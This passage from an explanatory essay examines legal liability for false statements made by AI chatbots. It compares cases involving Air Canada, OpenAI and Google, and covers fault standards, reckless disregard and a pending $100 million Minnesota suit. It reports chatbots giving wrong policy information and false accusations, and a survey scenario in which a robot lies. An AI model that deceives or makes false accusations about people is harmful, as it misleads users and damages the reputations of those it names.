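| Moffatt | The airline's actual policy | Air Canada's | Nobody's belief, only the airline's care | A link to the correct policy didn't make his reliance unreasonable |
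| Walters | The actual complaint, which didn't mention him | Not decisive, because the claim failed on other grounds | OpenAI's | They helped to defeat the claim |
| Munich publishers | The publishers' actual conduct | Google's | Nobody's, for an injunction | Neither a disclaimer nor the chance to check removed liability |
| Starbuck | Google doesn't contend that the outputs are true | Google's, as Starbuck alleges | Google's, if he has to prove actual malice | No final ruling |

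Defamation law usually judges fault by what the defendant knew or should have known. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* assumes that algorithms can't form the necessary intent. Courts may therefore ask whether the company was reckless in how it designed, trained or deployed the model, or whether it failed to correct false statements after someone complained.

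Reckless disregard for the truth is harder to prove than Frankfurt's bullshit, though the two sound alike. Since 1968 the US Supreme Court has required evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the statement, and people at a company can't doubt a sentence they haven't seen. Once the victim complains, somebody there knows about it. If the company then lets its system keep repeating the accusation, a court can ask what that person believed, and the company's position is more like a liar's, whatever the model believes.

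The survey participants judged that the robot had lied, while the courts held companies responsible. Both can be right, because Kneer's story gave the robot the beliefs a liar needs, and none of the courts had to decide whether a machine can have such beliefs or whether anyone had lied. Air Canada owed Moffatt money for a chatbot's statement that, as far as the tribunal knew, nobody at the airline had believed or disbelieved.

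A pending case in Minnesota shows why a reader's knowledge matters to the damages. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, LTL LED alleges that a Google tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. The company says that customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it wants more than $100 million. If the allegation is right, the statement gave customers a reason to cancel only if they didn't know it was false.
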